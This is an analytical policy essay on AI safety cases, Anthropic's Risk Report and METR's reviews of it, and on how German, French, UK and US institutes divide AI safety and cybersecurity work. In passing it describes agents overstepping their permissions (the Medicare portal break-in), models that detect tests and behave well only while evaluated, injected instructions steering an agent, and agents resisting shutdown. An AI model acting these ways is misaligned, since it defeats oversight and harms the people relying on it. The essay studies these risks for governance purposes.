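British nuclear engineers formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries later adopted it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The developer starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A reviewer can reject one step and see how much of the argument depends on it.

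Safety cases are harder to apply to AI than to reactors, whose designers specify what each part should do, because a model's abilities emerge from training and its risks change when someone retrains it or connects it to new tools. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates of claims, arguments and evidence that developers can revise as a system changes.

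The UK institute has worked on safety cases for frontier models since 2024. A current example of this kind of argument comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment:

1. The models probably can't do much harm covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should cause little harm.
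3. Severe, unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour generally is very unlikely.
4. Severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations should also cause little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known kind or the kind that appears only in some situations.
6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the general kind.
7. Anthropic has considered the important routes to harm.
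8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It rates the conclusion from each as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong about misalignment, and the combined conclusion as "very unlikely" to be wrong. Combining them this way is reasonable only if the same well-hidden fault couldn't go undetected by all four.

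The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. The review may reveal a gap in the reasoning, but Claude's approval is weak evidence that Claude can be trusted.

### What a clean test result is worth

Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model has a serious hidden fault, and *d* the probability that the test reveals such a fault. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

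*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a fault, and a test would catch that fault 90 per cent of the time. A clean result lowers the probability of a fault to about 1.1 per cent. If faulty models often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 30 per cent of them, the probability after a clean result is still 7.2 per cent. If they always do so, the test provides no information. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how often a test would catch a fault, for example by running it on models they have deliberately made misaligned. This estimate may be too high, because real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

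Outside reviewers were similarly guarded about Anthropic's argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed it for METR, a non-profit evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in the safeguards and the alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

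A reviewer can thus agree with a safety case's conclusion but reject much of its reasoning. This matters for the next model because a safety case can't keep relying on limited ability as models improve. If a more capable model gets the same clean results, Anthropic will need better evidence about its behaviour or safeguards to justify the same conclusion.

The review was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments. METR has been more critical of other arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from models automating research and development. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),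 METR accepted that this risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR had extensive access to internal data for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't check them against that evidence, so they have to trust METR much as BSI's cloud customers have to trust an auditor.

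### Harm to a system and harm from it

One scholarly criticism is that security methods examine the wrong kind of harm. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that security protects a system from its surroundings, whereas safety protects the surroundings from the system. Threat models are built for security, so they are better suited to finding how someone could break into a chatbot than how the chatbot might harm people.

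Common methods of scoring threats are limited because they rate the severity of a vulnerability rather than problems in a system's overall design. Khlaaf adds that the scores are subjective. A system may also cause harm while doing exactly what its designers wanted. For example, a driverless car may have to get into the correct lane before a turn, but to be safe, it also needs a rule against entering that lane if this would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. A threat model that covers only attackers could miss the need for this rule.

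The institutes' methods have critics too. Khlaaf considers fault tree analysis, one of the UK institute's methods, unsuitable for AI because engineers developed it for hardware whose parts fail at random, whereas AI systems fail because of how people designed or trained them. Khlaaf also objects to testing a general-purpose model without specifying what people will use it for, since a model that is safe for writing advertisements may be unsafe for giving medical advice. Aviation authorities, by comparison, approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

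Part of the best reply to the criticism of threat models comes from Khlaaf herself. A threat is one type of hazard, so a threat model can be part of a wider safety assessment, and security failures can lead to physical harm. The agencies have also widened their threat models, most clearly in their 2026 guidance on AI agents. The criticism still applies to a company whose threat model lists only attackers.

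The institutes can defend their general tests too, since evaluators can measure whether a model can explain how to make a virus without knowing where it will be used. They can also use a fault tree to work out which steps to test without assuming that the steps fail at random. But Khlaaf is right that the setting matters for everyday harms, and a hospital can learn little about its own appointment assistant from a good score on a general test.

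### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) criticizes frontier safety frameworks, arguing that they fit the definition of security better than that of safety. In these documents, developers set danger thresholds for their models and promise safeguards for any model that crosses one. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's values determine what is tolerable. In computing, a security policy divides a system's possible states into permitted and forbidden ones, and the system's owner writes the policy. Singhal considers the frameworks closer to security because a developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

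A gun in a cabinet that only its owner can open is secure, but other people's safety also depends on the owner, the law and the customs around guns. Similarly, a model that stays within its developer's limits may still become part of a harmful system, because it can't verify a customer's purpose or detect how other programs use its answers.

Singhal acknowledges the main objection, that frameworks already consider how people will use a model and how much harm remains after safeguards. Starting with a model's abilities is practical, since the developer knows them first and no government has stated what risk of an AI catastrophe the public would accept. A company's threshold at least gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic had to set an early warning threshold before METR could argue that Anthropic's models may have crossed it.

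This reply shows that the frameworks are useful but doesn't give companies the authority to set limits for everyone else. In its August report, Anthropic said it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. There may be good scientific reasons to revise them, but Anthropic decided on the changes and also has to meet the thresholds. Singhal's proposed remedy includes incident reports that name the people who made the decisions as well as describe what the model did.

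The criticism applies to AIC4 in a milder form. BSI leaves the cloud customer to decide how much risk is acceptable, although the customer's own clients may suffer if the decision is wrong.

### An analysis that begins with the loss

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommended System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for AI agents, because security problems often arise from the way models, people, tools and safeguards interact. STPA came from research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on accidents that happen even though no single component breaks. The method could serve both cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes.

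Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, then ask what could cause them. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent install security updates on its servers. The losses might be injury to a patient and the theft of medical records. One hazard is that a server with a known flaw stays unpatched, and another is that a server restarts during surgery.

The analysts then draw the system as a set of controllers. An administrator gives the agent its goal, the agent sends commands to the servers, and both receive information about the results. For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe.

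| How a command can be unsafe | Example for "install the update" |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The agent skips the update, and an intruder uses the flaw |
| The controller gives it in the wrong circumstances | The agent restarts a server while surgeons need it |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent installs the update before the backup is ready |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent breaks off halfway and leaves the server unusable |

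Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. The agent could skip an update because an attacker hid an instruction in a message, because its goal rewards it for avoiding restarts, or because a faulty program reports that the update is already installed. An administrator who sees only uptime might not notice any of these causes. All three lead to the same rule: the hospital must install every security update within a fixed period, at a time when no operation depends on the server, and something other than the agent must enforce this.

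With STPA, the hospital therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether the danger is an attacker or the agent. A cybersecurity auditor can check that the rule exists and that the agent has no permission to change it, and a safety institute can measure how often the agent tries to bypass it. STPA also gives both a reason to choose those checks, which a general list of controls or a standard benchmark may not.

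The agencies recommend STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA focused on security, and CAST, a related method for investigating incidents. Investigators of the Australian Medicare breach could use CAST to examine OpenAI's missing safeguards, the flaw in the portal and the late warning together, instead of looking for one root cause.

STPA won't show that a system is safe enough. It produces scenarios and rules but no probabilities, and analysts can overlook a scenario. It also needs a definite system to analyse, so the hospital can apply it more easily than a developer whose model has thousands of unknown uses. Such a developer could start with the uses it knows about or permits.

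### Voluntary commitments and binding rules

Developers can refuse an institute's tests or limit what an evaluator publishes, so even good evidence depends partly on the developers' cooperation. BSI president Claudia Plattner rejected this arrangement in October 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reports her view that all the large providers, whether in the United States or China, give far too little attention to the security of their systems. She argues that if they can't prevent uncontrolled attacks by their agents, they should answer for the consequences, possibly through legal liability.

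Plattner wants technical rules on an AI's owner, task and permissions, and a body that checks compliance. Such rules suit the agencies' methods because an auditor can verify ownership and permissions. In the Medicare case, a reliable digital identity might have let the portal's operators trace OpenAI's agent long before the company told them about it. But an agent can have a registered owner and a clear task and still exceed its permissions, as this one did, so tests of behaviour would remain necessary.

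The American accord of September 2026 relies on the companies' own promises. *Trump setzt bei KI-Unternehmen auf unverbindliche Selbstregulation* (2026), a commentary by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, criticises the accord because the companies largely monitor themselves and agree on safety standards with one another. The deadlines the companies later accepted make their promises easier to check, but the accord is not legally binding.

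Voluntary access has advantages. Two weeks after signing the accord, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that this lets outsiders examine information that would be commercially sensitive or useful to criminals if published. A company that wants advice may also show evaluators its problems, while one that expects a fine may hand over only the documents the law requires. The METR reviews are evidence that voluntary access can produce real criticism, but they are poor evidence about companies that have never invited a comparable review, and a company has less reason to invite one the more it has to hide.

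Germany's BSI is preparing to help enforce the EU AI Act. In its *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), submitted to the German parliament in March, BSI welcomes the government's draft law, which makes the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) the central point of contact. Under the draft, BSI would report suspected security defects in high-risk AI systems and work with BNetzA to write binding instructions for technical tests. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, BSI would also authorise the bodies that assess whether products meet the law's requirements.

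Under such a law, the maker of an insecure face recognition system couldn't avoid scrutiny by declining an invitation. But the powers BSI describes are much narrower than Plattner's demand, because they cover only cybersecurity in uses the law classifies as high-risk. The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and a chatbot that gives dangerous answers may have no security defect for BSI to report.

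Lawmakers could require developers of the most capable models to give an independent evaluator access and let it publish its disagreements, with redactions only to prevent specific dangers or protect trade secrets. If the law did not specify the tests, the evaluator could replace a test once models had learned to recognise it, without waiting for a new law.

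## Whether one public body should do both jobs

An independent evaluator also needs a place in government. It could work inside the cybersecurity agency with people who already handle secrets and know how intruders operate, but developers might cooperate more if it were separate from every body that can issue orders. Germany, France, the UK and the US have each arranged this differently.

| Country | Who tests frontier models | Who protects computer systems | How the two are linked | Legal powers close to the testers |
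|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | DE-AISI | BSI | BSI is one of two agencies that form the institute's core | Enforcement powers of BSI and BNetzA |
| France | INESIA | ANSSI | ANSSI supplies some of INESIA's researchers and engineers | ANSSI's checks on operators of vital services |
| UK | AI Security Institute | NCSC | Joint projects | None |
| US | CAISSI | CISA | A joint task force, and growing White House involvement | Export controls, in the hands of the Commerce Department |

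### Germany: security from BSI, safety from BNetzA

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute, DE-AISI. Germany had endorsed the creation of such institutes at the Seoul summit two years earlier. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, its goal was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system had drawn attention to the plan.

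Germany's AI safety institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, dpa-AFX reported in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now it is a "virtual" institution that draws on the existing capacities of BSI and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways. Before the institute opened, analysing AI models was mainly BSI's job, according to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*. BSI now covers cybersecurity and BNetzA covers safety more broadly. Together they examine what leading models can do, especially in hacking, and increasingly the risk of losing control of them, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

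This division has the same weakness as the general distinction between safety and security. If an agent with a research task broke into a German government website, as OpenAI's did in Australia, BSI could claim the case because of the break-in and BNetzA because the agent exceeded its task. If a chatbot explained how to grow a virus, the case would not clearly belong to either agency, because nobody would have attacked a computer and a network regulator has no obvious expertise in biology. The two agencies can settle such cases between themselves while the institute is small, but a developer or hospital with something to report would still struggle to tell from the two labels whom to call.

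The institute's scope is also unsettled. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, found that the council's decision seemed to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while later government statements promised a broader scope. In a second phase, the institute is to grow and take on more subjects. It is to study both the opportunities and the risks of advanced AI, and pass security findings to companies and civil society. In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the permanent legal structure. The institute will be based in Berlin only for the first phase, and the state of Saarland, which had offered to cover its rent for a time, still hopes to host the second.

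Little has been reported since the institute opened. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the digital and interior ministries share responsibility for it, and that neither had answered a question about posts and budget by 1 September. A Berlin conference later that month scheduled a panel on building the institute, with speakers from BNetzA, BSI and the UK institute (AI & Data Summit, *Building a German AI Security Institute*, 2026).

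### France: four bodies and no new agency

France set up its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in early 2025 without making it a separate legal entity. Its researchers and engineers come from ANSSI (the national cybersecurity agency), Inria (the computing research institute), LNE (the national testing laboratory) and PEReN (a government centre of expertise on digital regulation). ANSSI's parent body, the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, steers the institute jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

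INESIA presented its work at a public event on 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four strands:

- *Cybersecurity*: how much a model can contribute to an attack on a computer system.
- *Agents*: the notice repeats the description of the cybersecurity strand here, probably by mistake.
- *Weapons*: what sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models share.
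- *Information manipulation*: how models position themselves on narratives in public debate.

ANSSI contributes most visibly to the first strand. It published a technical report with Inria and PEReN on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. The report's starting point is that advanced models can analyse source code and carry out complex technical tasks. ANSSI points out that defenders could use the same abilities to find flaws quickly. INESIA's results inform advice on securing information systems, including the deployment of agents, and the detection of foreign information campaigns. They also support the application of the EU AI Act, so the French institute is closer to regulation than the German one is meant to be.

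For 2027, INESIA plans to strengthen its evaluation methods, build French expertise in attacking models, follow the diagnosis of incidents and cooperate more with institutes abroad. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) also describes a political purpose, since France is far behind the United States and China in building models and hopes to have more influence on their safety. In October, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

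### The UK and the US: two bodies that cooperate

In the UK, the AI Security Institute leads on testing models and the NCSC leads on protecting systems. In the Zero Energy test, for example, the NCSC reviewed the network's design, the institute ran the models, and the NCSC turned the result into advice for IT teams.

The NCSC also helped the institute tighten its test environments after agents acted against real people. Wählisch notes that the institute had not actively monitored what its agents did online. Testers working inside a cybersecurity agency might have noticed the lack of monitoring sooner, but the two bodies could fix it without merging.

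In the US, CAISSI leads on testing models and CISA on protecting systems. In November 2024 CAISSI, then still called the AI Safety Institute, set up a task force on AI and national security that included CISA and the National Security Agency. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and CAISSI's revised mission puts more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Wählisch takes the revision as a warning of how easily a new administration can redirect an institute. If the planned transfer of senior CAISSI officials goes ahead, the White House will do much of the coordinating.

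CAISSI and CISA both worked on securing AI agents in 2026, so separation has already led to some overlap. The guidance that CISA co-wrote lists no safety institute publications, which suggests that the two bodies could share more than they do.

### Whether developers would hold models back

A developer can refuse to give DE-AISI access to an unreleased model, so the institute needs developers to be willing to work with it. Pralle and colleagues explain why placing the institute within BNetzA could be a problem. BNetzA also supervises the market under the AI Act. If DE-AISI's testers found a serious fault in an unreleased model, BNetzA could, if necessary, ask the European Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models. A developer that foresees this may decide not to show DE-AISI any models.

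The threat is limited because the Commission's AI Office can already investigate any general-purpose model on the European market, whatever DE-AISI knows. The developer's additional risk comes mostly before release. But that is also when access benefits a government most, so the argument still partly holds.

Pralle and colleagues suggest that DE-AISI might give BSI and BNetzA only general findings, not confidential information about particular developers. This would be hard to follow in the first phase, when the two agencies are doing the institute's work. It could also deprive BSI of some of the most useful results. A hospital gains much more from hearing that a model can break into its patient database than from hearing that models are getting better at hacking. Under a better rule, the testers would keep what they learn about the developer to themselves, but BSI could tell other companies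 about flaws that the model finds in their software.

The groups that want a clear separation from regulation have different interests. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* represents the views of more than 2,300 digital companies, including nearly all the global ones. Bitkom wants to limit the institute to research and situation reports for the government on offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and to leave data protection, consumer protection, labour law and AI ethics to other bodies. That would avoid duplicate work, but it would also spare Bitkom's members another public critic on subjects where they are already regulated.

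The Institute for Law & AI is a think tank rather than an industry group. Its researchers study the legal problems of advanced AI, so they have a professional interest in a strong institute that would use their work. Kira, a German organisation concerned with AI risks, has also lobbied for an independent scientific body without regulatory powers, according to its parliamentary lobby register entry, *AI Security Institute* (2025). Because a risk-focused group wants this too, the argument can't be only a pretext for companies to avoid regulation.

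None of the four countries has properly tested whether one body should do both jobs. The UK institute has obtained unreleased models without the power to give orders, but the NCSC lacks that power too. British experience therefore supports keeping testers separate from enforcement, but it is little evidence on whether to keep them separate from a cybersecurity agency. Another explanation for the British success, from Bitkom, is that developers share models with the institute because its research is good enough to help them. Pralle and colleagues add that the UK institute, too, has had difficulty getting access to models before release.

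BSI's lack of access to Mythos Preview is not evidence against DE-AISI, because DE-AISI did not exist when Anthropic chose the first users. The American case could be more informative, because CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. If developers have shared less with CAISSI since then, the German worry is justified, even for an institute with no powers of its own.

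Germany could collect better evidence by recording every request for early access, the developer's answer and the reason given, and comparing the results with British ones for the same models. If France's INESIA gets unreleased models on terms similar to the UK institute's while also helping to apply the AI Act, developers' fear of regulators probably doesn't decide who gets access.

### Pay and legal form

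Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants world-leading experts who can quickly test new models such as Mythos, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Such people can earn far more at AI companies than on German public pay scales. A rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* also prevents federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn.

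Pralle and colleagues therefore favour a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. Their precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which has this legal form and its own law. SPRIND can decide for itself to pay more where it has compelling reasons. It can also carry 30 per cent of its annual federal funding across financial years. If DE-AISI had a budget of €75 million and the same rule, it could keep up to €22.5 million for later uses such as renting computing power when an important model comes out. The government would still appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information.

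Bitkom demands at least €100 million for the institute's first two years and at least €75 million a year in the long term, which would put its funding roughly level with that of the British institute it is modelled on. Bitkom also wants the government to release the money in stages as the institute hires top people, starting with a technical head of international standing, which would make it harder to fill the new institute with whoever is available.

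The pay argument is sound, but it supports an exemption from the pay rules more than separation from BSI. The UK institute is part of a government department and still pays more than the rest of the civil service. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that a company would gain none of SPRIND's advantages without the right law, and that a public authority might be able to get similar ones. If parliament exempted only a new company, BSI could lose its AI specialists to that company. Figures on how long DE-AISI takes to fill technical posts, and how many candidates decline offers because of pay, would show whether the present arrangement can work.

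### Secrets and scarce specialists

A cybersecurity agency has staff with security clearances and protected computers for classified material. A new company would have to acquire both. Bitkom wants a law that would give DE-AISI access to classified information in the medium term, so the institute could start without it. But Bitkom also says that secure computing facilities are a condition for getting models to test. In its first year or two, an independent institute might therefore be less able than BSI to secure the models it is lent.

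Few people can judge what an advanced model could do to a hospital network, and separate public bodies compete to hire them. Demand for assessments of systems containing AI is so high at France's ANSSI that the agency issued a tender for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations (La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode*, 2026). ANSSI can at least share the work with Inria and PEReN instead of competing with them for staff.

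German researchers have proposed something similar. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum argues for a "roof" that connects BSI, BNetzA, AI developers, industry and science, rather than simply another centre. The proposal would include academic researchers in the institute, and two of the organisations behind it, DFKI and CISPA, have sites in Saarbrücken, which wanted to host the institute. Even so, Baum's point about fragmentation is a good one, and Bitkom also wants to avoid duplicating the work of BSI and BNetzA.

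Some duplication is useful, though. The American and British results for DeepSeek V4 Pro differed, which showed how much the results depend on the choice of tests. If Germany had a single body, an error in its tests might go unnoticed unless a foreign institute happened to test the same model.

### Who acts on a finding

Wählisch is more concerned with what happens after testers find something than with which public body they belong to. The UK institute can't compel companies and depends on them for access, so it could lose their future cooperation if it criticizes them strongly. Companies can also mention government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found.

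A joint body could shorten the process of fixing a problem once it is found, because BSI can give orders to operators in critical sectors. BSI's powers don't cover the developer of a dangerous model, so DE-AISI would have to bring in the AI Office, and that might make developers withhold their models from testing. Developers have some reason to withhold models whenever a test can reliably lead to an order, even if separate bodies run the tests and issue the orders.

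Germany could reduce the problem by publishing in advance which findings DE-AISI must report, to whom and how soon. Developers would then know that a minor weakness would stay confidential, while strong evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon would go to the AI Office. Some developers would still refuse, but they could no longer give uncertainty about the institute's role as their reason.

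### Whether a cybersecurity agency narrows the agenda

An agency that has spent decades on cybersecurity may test AI models mainly for their hacking ability. The German case gives some grounds for this worry, since the National Security Council framed its decision around cybersecurity and BSI supplies that expertise. But despite BSI's involvement, the institute's first phase also covers loss of control.

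The gap is clearer in biology. Pralle and colleagues want DE-AISI to look beyond general-purpose chatbots to specialised models such as genome language models, which might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A network regulator and a cybersecurity agency are poorly equipped to assess such models. Pralle and colleagues also warn that the institute could lose focus if it defined frontier AI too broadly. According to Wählisch, researchers at Germany's DFKI want it to have a much wider scope, covering privacy, ethics, human oversight and AI use in areas such as healthcare and employment.

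France offers evidence against the worry. ANSSI describes itself as the national authority on cyber issues linked to AI, yet INESIA also tests what models know about biology and chemistry and how they treat political narratives. On the day of INESIA's event, ANSSI, Inria, PEReN and the data protection authority CNIL released PANAME, a free tool that checks whether a model has retained personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). Bitkom would keep privacy, among other subjects, away from DE-AISI.

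The breadth may come more from ANSSI's partners than from ANSSI. CNIL brought a privacy regulator's interests to PANAME, and the technical report that ANSSI helped to write is about cybersecurity. ANSSI's list of INESIA's four strands also doesn't mention loss of control, which the German institute studies. A joint body's scope seems to depend on which other organisations take part and what the government asks of them. A separate institute won't necessarily have a broad scope either, since CAISI is separate from CISA and has a narrower agenda than the UK institute.

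Germany could therefore widen DE-AISI's agenda by adding a biology laboratory or a research institute to its core, without first removing BSI. The plans for the second phase include new subjects but don't yet show who would work on them. The institute could publish how it divides its staff, computing power and tests among the risks, even if it had to keep the results secret. If most of these resources still went to hacking at the end of 2027, and its work on biological weapons and loss of control consisted of a few reports based on other countries' tests, the critics would have been right about the agenda.

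## What each tradition leaves out

A biology laboratory would fill one gap in the German institute's agenda, but both traditions have other gaps. The table below compares one main document from each: the guidance on AI agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026, and the AI Security Institute's research agenda of May 2025.

A risk is marked *in detail* if the document explains how the harm comes about or how to test for it, with an example or a method. It is marked *mentioned* if the document names it without such an explanation, and *absent* if the document doesn't name it. The marks for the guidance cover roughly the first third, which describes the risks, but not the practical advice that follows. The marks for the agenda cover the general approach, the chapters on cyber misuse, crime and autonomous systems, and the short descriptions of the other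 risk areas. The last column lists other documents that cover the same risk.

| Risk | Agencies' guidance on agents | UK institute's agenda | Also covered in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Absent | Mentioned: a priority, details withheld | The institute's trends report |
| Loss of control | Mentioned: agents that avoid shutdown | In detail | The institute's trends report |
| Model theft | Absent | In detail, with an AI system as the thief | BSI's catalogue, on copying through queries |
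| Privacy | Mentioned: "privacy breaches" | Absent | BSI's catalogue |
| Bias | Mentioned: linked agents may amplify it | Absent | BSI's catalogue |
| Manipulation of users | Mentioned: flattering or deceptive behaviour | Mentioned: a priority | The institute's trends report, on political persuasion |
| Insecure AI-written code | Absent | Mentioned: only as sabotage | BSI's catalogue |
| Supply chains | In detail | Absent | The 2023 guidelines |
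| Failures in ordinary businesses | In detail | Mentioned: staff who rely on wrong outputs | BSI's catalogue |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | ANSSI's risk analysis, but only on dependence on suppliers |

Some marks are open to dispute. The agencies received a lower mark for loss of control because only one sentence concerns an agent that resists being stopped. A reader could argue for a higher mark, since the agencies describe specification gaming and deception at some length. The documents also have different purposes, and one would not expect advice on office agents to discuss biological viruses.

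West, Hubbard and Friedman compared several AI frameworks for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. They found few earlier comparisons and concluded that the frameworks complement each other, which is plausible for most rows of the table. A row marked "absent" is a real gap only if no other public body has the task, or if the body that has it lacks the means to do it.

### Harms outside the agencies' view

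Suppose a bank's AI model rejects reliable applicants from poor districts because it learned from decades of such rejections. As with the burst pump, there was no attack. Rescorla (2026) also warns of such failures in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. The bank's security team has little reason to look for this fault, but financial regulators, data protection authorities and courts can deal with unfair lending, so a cybersecurity agency can reasonably leave the matter to them.

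Responsibility for decisions made in training is harder to assign. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks and never for stopping to ask, the agent may learn to push on when it should ask. A hospital that uses the agent can restrict its permissions but can't change what the developer rewarded. The agencies can't order the developer to change the rewards, and the British and American institutes can only ask. The gap is smaller in the EU because of the AI Office's powers. Institutes elsewhere already study the problem and mainly lack the authority to require changes.

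The agencies' method also has trouble with risks that have no particular organisation as a victim, such as a pandemic that starts with a chatbot's advice, because each organisation's threat model lists mainly what that organisation could lose. The institutes do have the task of addressing these risks, along with the biologists and access to models that it requires.

The clearest gap in the table is concentration of power, in which a few companies or officials control so much AI that nobody can check them. No single institution is responsible for this risk. Competition authorities can act against a company that abuses its position in a market, but they have no obvious role if a minister replaces officials who might refuse an unlawful order with AI agents that carry out every order. A security audit or a test for misalignment might not reveal a fault, because the system could be secure and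 the agents would be doing what their user asked.

### What the institutes leave to others

The UK institute's agenda lists three ways for its research to have an effect: informing governments, turning findings into international standards, and advising developers. It does not include advising organisations that buy AI tools, such as a dental practice buying an AI receptionist. These organisations probably need help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37 per cent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

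The NCSC and BSI already advise small organisations and give guidance on older IT, so the institutes don't need to. The UK institute plans to study which systems and organisations are most vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks, but the NCSC is responsible for persuading companies to replace unsupported servers.

The AI Security Institute pays more attention to everyday failures than its reputation suggests. Its Societal Resilience team monitors how people use advanced AI in different settings and reports to the government. The institute gives the examples of AI tools that undermine learning in schools and operators who rely on wrong outputs. In April 2026 it also published research on reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But the team's job is to advise ministers, so a school will need another source to find out how often a tutoring tool misleads its pupils.

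Neither tradition fully covers insecure AI-written code. BSI warns programmers about it, while the institute's agenda covers the rarer case of an AI system deliberately planting flaws in a developer's software. Accidental flaws could do more damage because there is so much AI-written code. Gekker and colleagues report that AI generated about half of Google's new code by early 2026, and that evaluations show AI systems often write insecure code. With their existing powers, an institute could measure how often each new model writes insecure code, and an agency could pass the results on to software companies.

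### Bias and free speech in the UK institute's remit

When Rishi Sunak set up the UK institute in 2023, he wanted it to study every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The government said in February 2025 that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wanted the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and thought the public expected this of such a body. He added that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. He also warned of risks from the models themselves, so he did not confine the institute to misuse.

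In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". His claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, although an institute with a broad mandate can still do most of its work on a few subjects.

Critics replied that the government was abandoning a commitment. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact feared that internet platforms would be left to decide which data to train on.

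Some people suspected a political motive because of the timing. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language closely resembled a speech that the American vice-president, JD Vance, gave the same week, in which he urged governments not to be too cautious about AI. The resemblance is weak evidence of Kyle's reasons, because a British minister who wanted economic growth could have used the same language without any American influence.

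Kyle's best argument was that others were responsible for this work. But by his own description, one programme supports the development of remedies for bias and the other promotes responsible adoption. Neither obviously involves testing the leading models before release, which the institute is unusually well placed to do. The argument is also weaker now because the government dissolved Kyle's department in July 2026, which makes Birtwistle's question about who is responsible harder to answer than when he asked it.

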